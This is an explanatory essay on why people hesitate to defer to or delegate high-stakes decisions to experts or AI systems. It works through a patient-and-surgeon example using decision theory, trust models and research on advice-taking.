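# Why people are reluctant to let an expert or an AI decide when the stakes are high

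## What it means to hand over a decision

People often make important decisions themselves even when someone better qualified could make them. A patient turns down an operation that her surgeon recommends, an investor overrules a financial adviser, or someone asks an AI system for an analysis and then does what he already meant to do. Psychologists study this reluctance mostly by measuring how much weight people give to advice. Economists look at what people will pay to stay in charge, and philosophers discuss the matter as deference to experts. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes a wide gulf between expert and lay opinion on climate change, vaccines and economics, especially in the United States. Much political commentary assumes that ordinary people should defer more than they do. Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano (2025), in *Authority or Autonomy?*, point out that philosophers have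 mainly studied whether people should defer and psychologists whether they are willing to, with little work connecting the two questions.

Many people believe that we become more reluctant to hand over a decision as it becomes more important, which is plausible but may be wrong. Studies differ on what "handing over a decision" and "importance" mean, so testing this belief requires defining both carefully.

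### The surgeon's recommendation

Suppose a woman has had back and leg pain for two years. Her surgeon recommends fusing two of her vertebrae, an operation the surgeon has done several hundred times. She can respond in at least four ways, all of which might be called "trusting the doctor".

A patient considering an operation for pain can ask her surgeon for information, such as how often the operation relieves the pain, how often it goes wrong, and what happens to people who wait. She can take advice by asking what the surgeon would do, weighing his answer alongside her physiotherapist's opinion and her own dread of hospitals, and then making up her mind. She can defer, concluding that the operation is right simply because the surgeon thinks so. Or she can delegate, telling the surgeon to decide and accepting whatever he chooses.

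Many people gladly ask for information and advice but are reluctant to defer or delegate, because information and advice help them decide without taking the decision away from them. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared people's reactions to several kinds of help, including a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, and guidance on how to decide. People often preferred the information. A summary by the British Psychological Society adds that a recommendation for an option can also be welcome when someone has explicitly asked an expert for it, as a patient might ask a surgeon.

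Deference is harder to define. Worsnip and colleagues define it roughly as forming one's beliefs on the basis of expert testimony, which would cover almost anyone who has ever believed a doctor. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (Brown, 2025) sets out two rival views of how much of her own judgment a patient has to give up. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that once the patient has good grounds to regard the surgeon as an authority, his belief should replace her own reasons on the matter. He will sometimes be wrong, but less often than she would be, so over the long run she does better by adopting his view wholesale. Jennifer Lackey objects that this would commit a patient to believing even an outrageous claim if an authority made it. She would have the patient weigh the surgeon's word as evidence, along with whatever other evidence she has. A patient who does this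 is taking advice rather than deferring, though in a consulting room the difference can be very small. Lackey herself grants that someone who understands too little of the subject is almost bound to defer.

Delegating a decision means giving someone else the authority to make it, while deferring means accepting their belief about what is best. A person can do either without the other. A patient defers without delegating if she signs the consent form herself only because her surgeon thinks the operation is best. She delegates without deferring if she doubts that he is right but is worn out by the question and tells him to choose.

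A patient in the UK cannot fully hand over the decision to have an operation. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, says that no one else can decide for an adult who has capacity (roughly, who is able to make the decision), and that doctors should explain this to a patient who asks them to decide. If she insists on not hearing even the basics of what the operation involves, the surgeon has to judge whether her consent is valid. Evidence about investors who delegate may not carry over to patients, because even the most trusting patient can veto an operation, while an investor who signs over a discretionary account cannot veto each trade.

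Interviews with patients support the distinction between being informed and being in charge. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, every patient wanted to hear the options and discuss them. They disagreed about who should make the final choice, and those who would leave it to the doctor said they would still have to consent. The older patients in *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship* also wanted a calm and thorough explanation, but most of them assumed that the doctor would choose the treatment. One 73-year-old woman said that "if the decisions are important, then he makes them alone anyway". Her remark runs against the idea that people are most reluctant to hand over important decisions, but she was describing what she expected of her doctor, which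 may not be what she wanted.

### What "stakes" covers

The stakes of a decision are how much better the good outcome is than the bad one for whoever lives with the result. For the woman with back pain, they are the difference between walking comfortably and having the same pain plus a complication.

People who call a decision "high-stakes" often mean more than that a lot could be lost. They may mean that the decision can't be undone. A patient who puts off spinal fusion for six months can change her mind in the fourth, but she can't reverse the surgery once she has had it. Being able to reverse a decision reduces the possible loss, since a mistake she can correct does less harm. It also lets her test the surgeon's judgement before committing herself to it. People may also be thinking about who bears the result. The patient lives with the back, the surgeon faces at most a complaint and a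 mark on his record, and her family lives with some of the consequences. A study that "raises the stakes" may have changed any of these things, and there is no reason to assume that people react to them all in the same way.

A decision's difficulty is separate from its stakes. Whether to remove a burst appendix is an easy decision even though a life is at stake, while choosing between two equally nice flats can be agonising. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* reports that people facing difficult decisions preferred paternalism, in which the adviser steers them, to full autonomy. This may partly show that people hand over high-stakes decisions, but the finding is about difficulty.

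The stakes in an experiment can be personal or described. Personal stakes are what the participant stands to gain or lose, which in a laboratory is nearly always money. Described stakes are consequences that the participant is only told about in a scenario. For example, she reads that a tumour may be malignant and says whose diagnosis she would follow, but she collects the same fee whatever she answers. Personal stakes are real but usually small. Researchers can make described stakes as large as they like, but it is hard to know whether anyone reacts to a tumour in a scenario as she would to her own. When two studies disagree about the effect of high stakes, the first thing to check is whether one paid participants for correct answers while the other only described the consequences.

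Suppose a surgeon is right more often than his patient would be on her own. Her expected loss from ignoring him is the difference in their accuracy multiplied by the stakes, so it grows as the stakes grow. Someone who cared only about the result should therefore become less reluctant to rely on him as the decision gets more serious. If people become more reluctant instead, either they don't believe the surgeon is more accurate, or they doubt that he is aiming at the result they want, or they care about something besides the result.

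To test whether higher stakes make people more reluctant to hand over a decision, a study needs to compare similar people who have the same adviser but different amounts at stake. Showing that people resist experts on grave matters is not enough, because they might resist just as much on trivial ones. Many studies that people cite as evidence of this effect lack such a comparison.

### Three ways to measure reliance

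The standard tool in psychology is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the "judge") gives a numerical estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise. The questions are usually humble. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* had people guess the number of coins in a jar, and other experiments ask for distances between cities. The researcher then calculates the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

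*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam as an example. Someone first estimates 400 km, is then told 500 km, and settles on 450 km. She has moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data from over 17,000 people and found an average weight of 0.39.

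This measure is useful because it records what people do, on a continuous scale. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats it as a behavioural measure of trust, richer than a yes-or-no answer, and notes that researchers now use it with AI aids as well as human advisers. But it reflects more than trust. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that a low weight reflects people's confidence in their own first answer as well as their lack of trust in the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists other possible causes: people anchor on the number they started from, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Researchers can't tell from a weight of 0.2 alone which of these causes are responsible.

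The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. If a participant moves away from the advice, researchers typically record a zero, as though she had ignored it, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the average. The larger limitation for the surgeon's patient is that she is deciding whether to have a spinal fusion, not estimating a number, so she cannot move 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. The judge also keeps the final say, so the experiment measures only advice-taking, not delegation.

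The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues offers a first, weak test of personal stakes, because some of the experiments it covers pay participants for accuracy and others do not. Payment was related to how much weight people gave advice when the researchers looked at it alone, but not independently once they accounted for how good the adviser seemed and how uncertain the quantity was. This compares payment with no payment, mostly across different experiments, and provides little evidence about the effect of a large sum.

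Economists more often let participants delegate for money. In a typical design, the participant answers a question and then chooses whether her own answer or another person's will determine her payment. Suppose that she has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the other person has a 70 per cent chance, she knows both figures, and a right answer pays £10. If she keeps the decision, she gives up an average of £1. The design therefore measures reluctance in money. Stating the odds can also remove most doubt about the other person's competence, so any remaining reluctance looks more like a wish for control. The delegation and the personal stakes are real, but a laboratory can put only a bonus at risk, not anyone's health, and in ordinary life patients aren't told the two percentages.

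For more serious decisions, researchers resort to imagined scenarios, in which they describe a situation and ask people what they would do. Of these designs, only this one can deal with cancer, ruin or prison. A well-made scenario can vary a single feature, such as the severity of the illness, and hold everything else fixed. However, the answers are people's predictions about themselves, along with whatever they think sounds sensible.

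### A preference for deciding alone

The broadest recent evidence that people like to decide for themselves comes from imagined scenarios. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. Participants read up to six dilemmas. In one, José can use money from the sale of his grandfather's land to buy his family either an orchard or a herd of animals. In another, Marcos must choose between helping a neighbour prepare his field before the rains and finishing work on his own field. For each dilemma, participants chose whether they would follow their gut feeling, deliberate privately, take friends' advice, or follow the most common advice from a number of strangers.

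In the first stage, people chose gut feeling or deliberation about 83 per cent of the time, with countries ranging from 69 per cent in China to 87 per cent in Slovakia. The figure was 72 per cent both in the Amazonian communities and in a later confirmatory stage. Participants also expected to feel better about themselves after deciding alone, by nearly one point on a five-point scale in the first stage, which suggests that self-image is part of the appeal. But outside the Amazonian communities, they expected other people in their culture to follow friends' advice about as often as those people's own judgement.

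Culture affected the strength of the preference but did not reverse it. People chose advice less often in samples that described themselves as more independent, and more often in samples that stressed relationships. But Bailey and colleagues found that a country's individualism had no effect on how much weight people gave to advice. Perhaps culture affects how people say they like to decide more than how they use numerical advice, but the two studies also measured culture differently.

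This bears less on the woman and her surgeon than the headlines suggested. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice?* (2025) reported that people would rather rely on themselves than on friends, family or experts, but the study's options did not include an expert. In the first two stages, choosing friends' advice also meant following it even against one's own reasoning and gut feeling, which is closer to deference than to taking advice. No option quite described someone who would consult her friends and then make up her own mind. The confirmatory stage dropped the condition about overriding one's own judgement, and self-reliance was still clearly the most common choice, though its share fell from 83 to 72 per cent. That stage also used fewer dilemmas and a different mix of countries, so the fall cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

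Grossmann and colleagues described the stakes but did not vary them systematically, so their study cannot show whether reluctance grows as the stakes rise. It did find a difference between kinds of dilemma. People chose advice 24 per cent of the time when deciding between two attractive options, but only 8.5 per cent when their own interests conflicted with someone else's. The researchers suspect that people were concerned about their reputation, since asking others whether to help a neighbour looks bad.

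José's choice will shape his family's life for decades, but in the scenario the orchard and the herd are similarly attractive, so he loses little by picking either. There may be no right answer for an adviser to know. For the woman with back pain, however, one option may well leave her in less pain than the other, and her surgeon is more likely than she is to know which.

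## How much trust a decision requires

A surgeon who recommends spinal fusion may be wrong, so his patient has to work out how sure of him she needs to be before she agrees to it. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a rule for this in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), and later models of trust have built on it.

Coleman thought of trust as a bet. In an earlier essay, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982), he tells of a Norwegian shipowner who rang the London merchant bank Hambros one Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000, and he needed the money within half an hour. The manager arranged it in minutes, without a contract. Hambros would earn interest and future business if the shipowner was honest and able to pay, and would lose the £200,000 if he wasn't.

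The patient's bet has the same parts. Let p be the probability that her adviser is right, G what she gains if he is, and L what she loses if he is wrong, both compared with walking away. Relying on him is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and walking away is worth nothing, so she should rely on him when

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. If she stands to lose as much as she stands to gain, the adviser has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times the gain, 0.99. (Coleman compared p/(1 − p) with L/G, which comes to the same thing. His p was the chance that the other person is trustworthy, but an honest adviser who is mistaken loses her the bet just as surely.)

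Multiplying G and L by the same number does not change the threshold. Suppose the shipowner's business was worth £10,000 to Hambros. The manager then needed to be about 95 per cent sure of him, and would have needed to be just as sure if the loan and the value of the business had both been ten times larger. If the loan had doubled and the value of the business had not, the threshold would have risen to nearly 98 per cent. The threshold rises when the loss grows relative to the gain, and people who say that a decision is too important to leave to someone else may often have this in mind. The same arithmetic applies to trustees, investment managers and other fiduciaries, who hold power over other people's property. *Definition of "fiduciary duties"*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, points out that a client can lose more through abuse of that power than the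 service was worth. Someone who hands over $100 for a service worth $5 to her needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of getting it.

The stakes are the difference between the good outcome and the bad one, L + G, and the threshold is L / (L + G), the share of the stakes that the patient could lose from his present position. This threshold can be very low in the gravest cases. A man with a burst appendix will probably die without surgery, so a failed operation leaves him little worse off than no operation. If L is a ninth of G, he should accept a surgeon whose chance of success is better than one in ten. Someone considering a cosmetic operation has less to gain and may need to be much surer.

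Coleman assumed that the person placing the bet neither likes nor dislikes risk. Most people dislike it, so the size of the stakes can affect their threshold. Suppose a woman has £20,000 and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that halving her money would hurt as much as doubling it would please her. Her threshold is barely above 0.50 when she stands to gain or lose £100, but rises to 0.63 when the amount is £10,000. The formula still holds, but G and L must measure how much the outcomes matter to her, which isn't proportional to the money.

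Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested whether larger stakes make people more cautious by offering them a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. People became much more cautious when the real payoffs were multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, but multiplying hypothetical payoffs made little difference. Nearly all the participants had made the low-payment choices first, which might have affected the result, so Holt and Laury later collected new data without that ordering. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites this and other experiments as extensive evidence that larger payoffs make people more averse to risk. A study that uses only hypothetical stakes could therefore underestimate how cautious people would be with large amounts of real money.

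People also become more cautious as the stakes rise when the risk comes from another person. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud (2005), in *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*, ran one in rural Bangladesh and found that people sent a smaller share as the sums grew, though most still sent a substantial fraction when the stakes were very large. Either a dislike of risk or a suspicion that recipients would be more tempted to keep larger sums could explain the decline. People in these games also consider more than the threshold. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust Versus Rationality*, argue that people trust others partly because they believe they should, and think about gain and loss less than economists suppose.

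### The expert or oneself

A sender in a trust game can safely keep her money, and Hambros could have safely refused the loan. The woman with back pain has no safe option, because waiting is a mistake if she needs the operation. Whether she should let the surgeon decide depends on which of them is more likely to choose correctly between surgery and waiting.

Let q be the probability that she would be right by herself. If she follows the surgeon she gets the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise, and if she decides alone she gets the same two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q. The difference between the two courses is

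(p − q) × (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome) = (p − q) × S,

where S is the stakes. S is positive by definition, so she does better to follow the surgeon whenever p is greater than q, at any stakes. Her attitude to risk makes no difference either. He offers her a better chance of the better outcome, and a cautious person wants that as much as a reckless one does. If he is right 85 per cent of the time and she would be right 70 per cent of the time, overruling him costs her 0.15S on average. That is £150 when the stakes are worth £1,000 to her, and £15,000 when they are worth £100,000.

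Coleman's comparison, between trusting someone and leaving things as they are, is easily confused with the comparison between trusting someone and deciding for oneself. Suppose an investor can leave her money in the bank, let a manager invest it, or pick the shares herself. The manager picks well with probability 0.85 and she does with probability 0.70, and a bad pick loses nine times what a good one gains. Investing is then worthwhile only if the probability of a good pick is above 0.9. Both of them fall short, so she should leave the money in the bank. The manager's unreliability is a good reason to stay out of the market but a bad reason to pick the shares herself, since she is less reliable than he is.

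The surgeon's advantage matters only when he and the patient disagree. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance on an AI as the probability that someone chooses its recommendation when it differs from the human one. If the surgeon's and patient's mistakes are independent, both will be right 59.5 per cent of the time and both wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. Only the surgeon will be right in 25.5 per cent of cases, and only the patient in 10.5 per cent. So they will disagree 36 per cent of the time, and the surgeon will be right in about 71 per cent of those disagreements.

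Perhaps she can do better than either of them by following him in some disagreements and overruling him in others, which amounts to taking advice rather than delegating. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who uses an AI in this way, and it works equally well for a surgeon. With the figures above, she will be right with probability

0.595 + 0.255 × (share of his correct advice that she accepts) + 0.105 × (share of his mistaken advice that she rejects),

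where both shares refer to cases in which they disagree. If she accepts 80 per cent of his correct advice and rejects 60 per cent of his mistakes, she reaches 0.862, slightly better than following him every time. If she accepts only 60 per cent of his correct advice, she drops to 0.811. Keeping the last word is worth something to her only if she can tell his good advice from his bad, and because he is right more often than she is, she should lean towards accepting it.

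Overruling an expert can also use up time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a hypothetical decision aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and a user who is right 60 per cent of the time without it. If she considers the aid's advice and rejects it, she has less time left for the problem and is right only 40 per cent of the time. If she accepts half the advice and can't tell good advice from bad, she is right 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than having no aid.

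### When the expert's mistakes are worse

All of this assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it. Suppose the surgeon tends to err by operating on backs that would have recovered, and the patient would mostly err by waiting too long. A fusion can't be reversed, so his mistakes would do more harm than hers.

The surgeon is wrong 15 per cent of the time and the patient is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so he is the better choice as long as his mistakes do less than twice as much harm as hers. The more accurate he is, the more harmful his mistakes can be and still leave him the better choice. If he were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, they could do up to six times as much harm as hers.

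Raising the stakes tenfold makes both kinds of mistake ten times as bad and leaves their ratio unchanged, so it gives her no new reason to overrule him. But there are now three possible outcomes instead of two, and dislike of risk matters again. Suppose the woman with £20,000 has a financial adviser whose mistakes cost one and a half times as much as her own. If her mistake would cost £100 and his £150, she should follow him. If hers would cost £10,000 and his £15,000, hers would leave her with half her money and his with a quarter. On the logarithmic scale, his mistake is then exactly twice as bad as hers, so she has no reason to prefer his judgment or her own. If the sums were any larger, she should decide for herself.

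In this case, a person reasonably becomes more reluctant to let an expert decide as the stakes rise. But this happens only if the expert's mistakes are already worse than her own before the stakes rise, and are large compared with what she has.

### Paying for a second opinion

A patient who is unsure of her surgeon can also have his recommendation checked. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, complained that Coleman's model omits this option, so a person who doesn't trust can only leave the game. In James's own model, an employer chooses between trusting a worker and paying to monitor him.

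Suppose a second opinion costs £300 and cuts the surgeon's error rate from 15% to 10%. If an error would cost the patient S, the second opinion saves her 0.05S on average, so it is worth buying only when S is more than £6,000. It would save her an average of £100 if £2,000 were at stake, and £5,000 if £100,000 were at stake.

A second surgeon could plausibly achieve this. *Beyond AI advice* analyses a procedure in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. If another surgeon who is also right 85 per cent of the time settles the patient's disagreements with the first surgeon, the final decision is right about 90 per cent of the time. If a friend who is no better at this than the patient settles them, it is right 84.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than following the first surgeon without asking anyone. These figures assume that the second surgeon's mistakes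 are independent of the first one's. Two surgeons who trained together and read the same scan will make some of the same mistakes, which makes the second opinion less useful.

The patient can also save money by waiting to see whether she disagrees with her surgeon before paying for a second opinion. When they disagree, he is right only 71 per cent of the time, so a second opinion is worth £300 once the stakes exceed about £2,100.

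People can check more on serious decisions without trusting the expert less. A patient who seeks a second opinion about a £100,000 decision, but not a £2,000 one, may think equally well of her surgeon in both cases. James, however, counts an employer who verifies the work as not trusting the worker. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk on the other person, and recommend scoring it that way. A researcher who counted the patient's second opinions as distrust would conclude that her trust falls as the stakes rise.

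### What people would pay for control

Economists use the term "control premium" for the amount people will give up to stay in charge of a decision. How this premium changes with the stakes determines whether it can explain people's reluctance to delegate serious decisions.

If people valued staying in charge at a fixed amount, they would keep small decisions and leave large ones to the expert, which is the opposite of being reluctant to defer when the stakes are high. If overruling the expert costs 15% of the stakes, a person who would give up £60 to stay in charge keeps the decision only when the stakes are below £400. For example, she would choose her own restaurant but let the surgeon choose her operation.

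The premium has to grow with the stakes, and how fast it grows matters. In the table below, as before, the expert is right with probability 0.85 and the person with probability 0.70.

| Stakes | Average cost of overruling the expert | Fixed premium of £60 | Premium of 20% of the stakes | Premium that grows with the square of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £30 | £60: keeps the decision | £40: keeps it | £4: delegates |
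| £1,000 | £150 | £60: delegates | £200: keeps it | £100: delegates |
| £3,000 | £450 | £60: delegates | £600: keeps it | £900: keeps it |

Overruling the expert loses her 15 per cent of the stakes, so she keeps every decision, large or small, if her premium is 20 per cent of the stakes, and delegates every decision if it is 10 per cent. A proportional premium can therefore explain why people refuse to hand over serious decisions, but not why they would be more reluctant to hand over those than trivial ones. To explain that difference, the premium has to grow faster than the stakes.

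The wish to look competent could work like a proportional premium. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who chooses between her own answer and an AI's while an evaluator watches how much she relies on the AI. Without a penalty for reliance, she should adopt the AI's answer whenever its accuracy exceeds her confidence in her own. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and the evaluator's penalty is equivalent to 10 percentage points of accuracy, she should keep her own answer whenever she is more than 75 per cent confident in it. Because the penalty is measured in accuracy, this cutoff is the same for a trivial task and a vital one.

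### Not knowing how good the expert is

The patient doesn't know exactly how often her surgeon is right. Suppose she thinks there are three chances in four that he is excellent and right 95 per cent of the time, and one chance in four that he is mediocre and right 55 per cent of the time. On average, he is right 85 per cent of the time. Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, only this average matters if she has to decide today, so she should treat him exactly like a surgeon she knows to be right 85 per cent of the time.

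Many people don't reason this way. They dislike odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In an extreme form, a person judges each option by the worst case she considers possible. The worst case for the surgeon is 0.55, below her own 0.70, so she decides for herself. Her 0.70 is probably a guess too, but she has years of experience with her own judgement and has met the surgeon only twice. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes people less willing to rely on the less familiar judge, who is nearly always the expert.

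Even this doesn't make her more reluctant as the stakes rise, because 0.55 is less than 0.70 whatever S is. For that, her dislike of unknown odds would have to grow with the stakes. Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017), in *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, did not find that this happens in general. High stakes made people more willing to accept unknown odds when they had a small chance of winning money or a large chance of losing it. A competent surgeon offers a large chance of a good outcome, which is neither case, so people could still become warier of him as the stakes rise.

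If she can put off the decision, her doubt about him gives her a reason to investigate. If she knew which kind of surgeon he was, she would follow the excellent one and overrule the mediocre one, and she would be right 88.75 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. Reliable information about his record is therefore worth 0.0375S to her, and she should be willing to pay £300 for it once S passes £8,000. Coleman made a similar point about bankers, who collect information to move their estimate of a borrower well above or well below the point of indifference. If the two possibilities were 0.75 and 0.95, she would follow the surgeon in either case, so learning his record would not change her decision.

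### Trust weighed against risk

Psychologists and management researchers often use a different model, by Mayer and colleagues. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that he will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control him. How much someone trusts him depends on her general readiness to trust people and on how she sees his ability, integrity and goodwill towards her. She then compares her trust with the risk she perceives, and takes the risk only if her trust is greater.

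Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from perceived risk. Perceived risk covers everything that makes the situation dangerous apart from the particular person being relied on, including the stakes, which they describe as both the possible gains and the possible losses. A patient's opinion of her surgeon can therefore stay the same while the operation becomes more frightening, until the risk exceeds her trust and she refuses. On this account, we should expect people to become more reluctant as they have more to lose.

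But the comparison leaves out the risk of relying on oneself. In one of the article's examples, a supervisor takes a risk by letting an employee handle an important account, because the employee may mishandle it. The supervisor may mishandle it too, and the more important the account, the more damage her mistakes will do. Mayer and colleagues do list the available alternatives among the circumstances that affect what trust leads to, but they don't compare the risk of trusting the employee with the risk of the supervisor relying on herself. Like Coleman's model, theirs suits a person who can refuse the bet and lose nothing.

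It may still describe how people think. Someone facing an operation may well ask whether it is dangerous to trust the doctor without asking whether it is more dangerous than trusting themselves. The article offers propositions for others to test and reports no experiment. Economists' delegation experiments could test this by telling participants how accurate they and the expert each are, making every mistake equally costly, and raising the payment for a right answer. Participants who compare the expert with themselves should delegate just as often as the payment rises. If participants delegate less, either the growing risk alone has put them off, or they want control and will pay a rising share of the stakes to have it.

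## What credentials show and what they leave out

The woman with back pain does better to follow her surgeon if he is more likely to be right than she is, but she would need to know what he knows to check that directly. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines a version of this problem in which two experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe, without relying on any opinion of her own about the subject. A patient with only one surgeon has much the same difficulty, except that the competing opinion is her own.

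The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Goldman replied that a patient may not know a surgeon's reasons for recommending an operation but can still have reasons to think they are good. He considered five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

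### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Experts' arguments help an outsider less than one might expect. When a surgeon points to something on a scan, the patient usually can't check whether he has read it correctly, or whether it is a good reason to operate. But she can follow a disagreement between two surgeons. If one answers every objection the other raises, and the other answers none of his, Goldman thinks she can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can reply that way without knowing much.

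The agreement of other experts can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how they came to agree. Suppose the patient begins with no idea whether surgery is right, and her surgeon is right 85 per cent of the time. Once he recommends surgery, she should be 85 per cent sure of it, which is odds of 5.7 to 1. If a second surgeon agrees, she should multiply those odds by

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong).

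Suppose a patient is 85 per cent sure that her surgeon is right. A second surgeon who is equally accurate and decides independently will agree 85 per cent of the time if the first is right and 15 per cent of the time if he is wrong. His agreement is therefore 5.7 times as likely if the first surgeon is right, and it should make her 97 per cent sure. But if he trained under the first surgeon and backs him nine times out of ten whether he is right or wrong, his agreement leaves her at 85 per cent. If he would agree 95 per cent of the time when the first surgeon is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong, his agreement should make her 90 per cent sure.

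Goldman used this reasoning to argue that novices shouldn't simply count experts. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. He says Goldman's formal argument for that principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. Copied opinions can be informative. For example, if a junior surgeon copies a senior one because she has watched many of his patients recover, her agreement is some evidence that he is reliable.

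Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. The people who award a credential confirm that its holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very doubtful.

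An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman describes a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did. A bias that runs through a whole profession is harder to detect, because a colleague who gives a second opinion is likely to share it.

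Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice has about which expert to trust. Judging an expert's past answers seems to take as much expertise as judging the present one, but his solution is that many claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a patient can see that a treatment worked without understanding why. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for the people they train.

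Few patients, however, see enough of a surgeon's record to learn much from it. Suppose a patient knows three people who had good results from the same surgeon. Three good results in a row are only about twice as likely from a surgeon who succeeds 90 per cent of the time as from one who succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Some of the three might also have recovered without surgery. Goldman's test is whether treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, and the patient can't apply it because she has no untreated cases for comparison.

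### A good average and an unusual case

A patient needs to know whether her surgeon is right about her back today. Even a reliable credential shows only that he was competent on average, over the range of cases his examiners had in mind, on the date they passed him.

Suppose that he is right in 90 per cent of all back problems. Four-fifths of these are routine, and he gets 95 per cent of them right. The other fifth are unusual, and he gets only 70 per cent of those right:

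0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

General practitioners and physiotherapists deal with most of the routine problems, so a specialist sees a disproportionate share of the unusual ones. If a specialist is right about 95 per cent of routine problems and 70 per cent of unusual ones, and four-fifths of his patients have unusual problems, he is right about only 75 per cent of his patients overall. A patient who knows that her problem is unusual should estimate his chance of being right at 70 per cent, however impressive his certificate.

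It would be easy to conclude that she should rely on him less. But an unusual problem is probably harder for her to judge too. If she would be right 70 per cent of the time about a routine problem and 50 per cent of the time about an unusual one, his advantage falls from 25 percentage points to 20, and she should still follow him. She goes wrong if she lowers her estimate of his accuracy and forgets to lower her own. She may know something important that he doesn't, such as that the pain began after a fall, but she can tell him about it and see whether he changes his mind. (People make a related complaint about AI systems, which they suspect of ignoring whatever is unique about their case.)

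Serious cases may be unusual more often than trivial ones, which complicates any comparison between the two. People might resist a specialist's advice in a serious case because they doubt that his general competence extends to it, and a researcher could mistake that doubt for an effect of the stakes.

A credential doesn't show how a surgeon's skill has changed since he earned it. A surgeon who qualified twenty years ago may have fallen behind, or he may have become much better than his examiners could have predicted. His recent results with similar patients would be more relevant to a patient considering surgery, but there may be very few of them. If he has operated on ten people with her condition and seven did well, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. A figure for a broader group of patients would be more precise but less relevant to her.

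### Why people discount advice

In most judge-advisor experiments, the advisers have no credentials to assess. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's guess for each and could revise their own. Each final answer that was more accurate than average earned one Israeli shekel, about $0.30. On average, the students moved 27 per cent of the way towards the advice. In the sample question, the first guess for the year the Suez Canal opened is 1905 and the adviser's guess is 1830, so moving 27 per cent of the way would give 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so moving halfway, to 1867 or 1868, would have been more accurate.

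Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate works well when both people are equally good guessers, because their errors partly cancel out. It makes sense to move further towards an expert, who is more accurate on average. *Context of advice* points out that giving an expert the same weight as oneself therefore already counts as discounting. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 39 per cent of the way overall. They moved only 48 per cent of the way even when the description of the adviser suggested high-quality advice, compared with 37 per cent when it was neutral and 32 per cent when it suggested poor advice. The 48 per cent figure drops to 41 per cent after an adjustment for studies that researchers may have left unpublished, although a separate test found no significant sign of that bias in this group.

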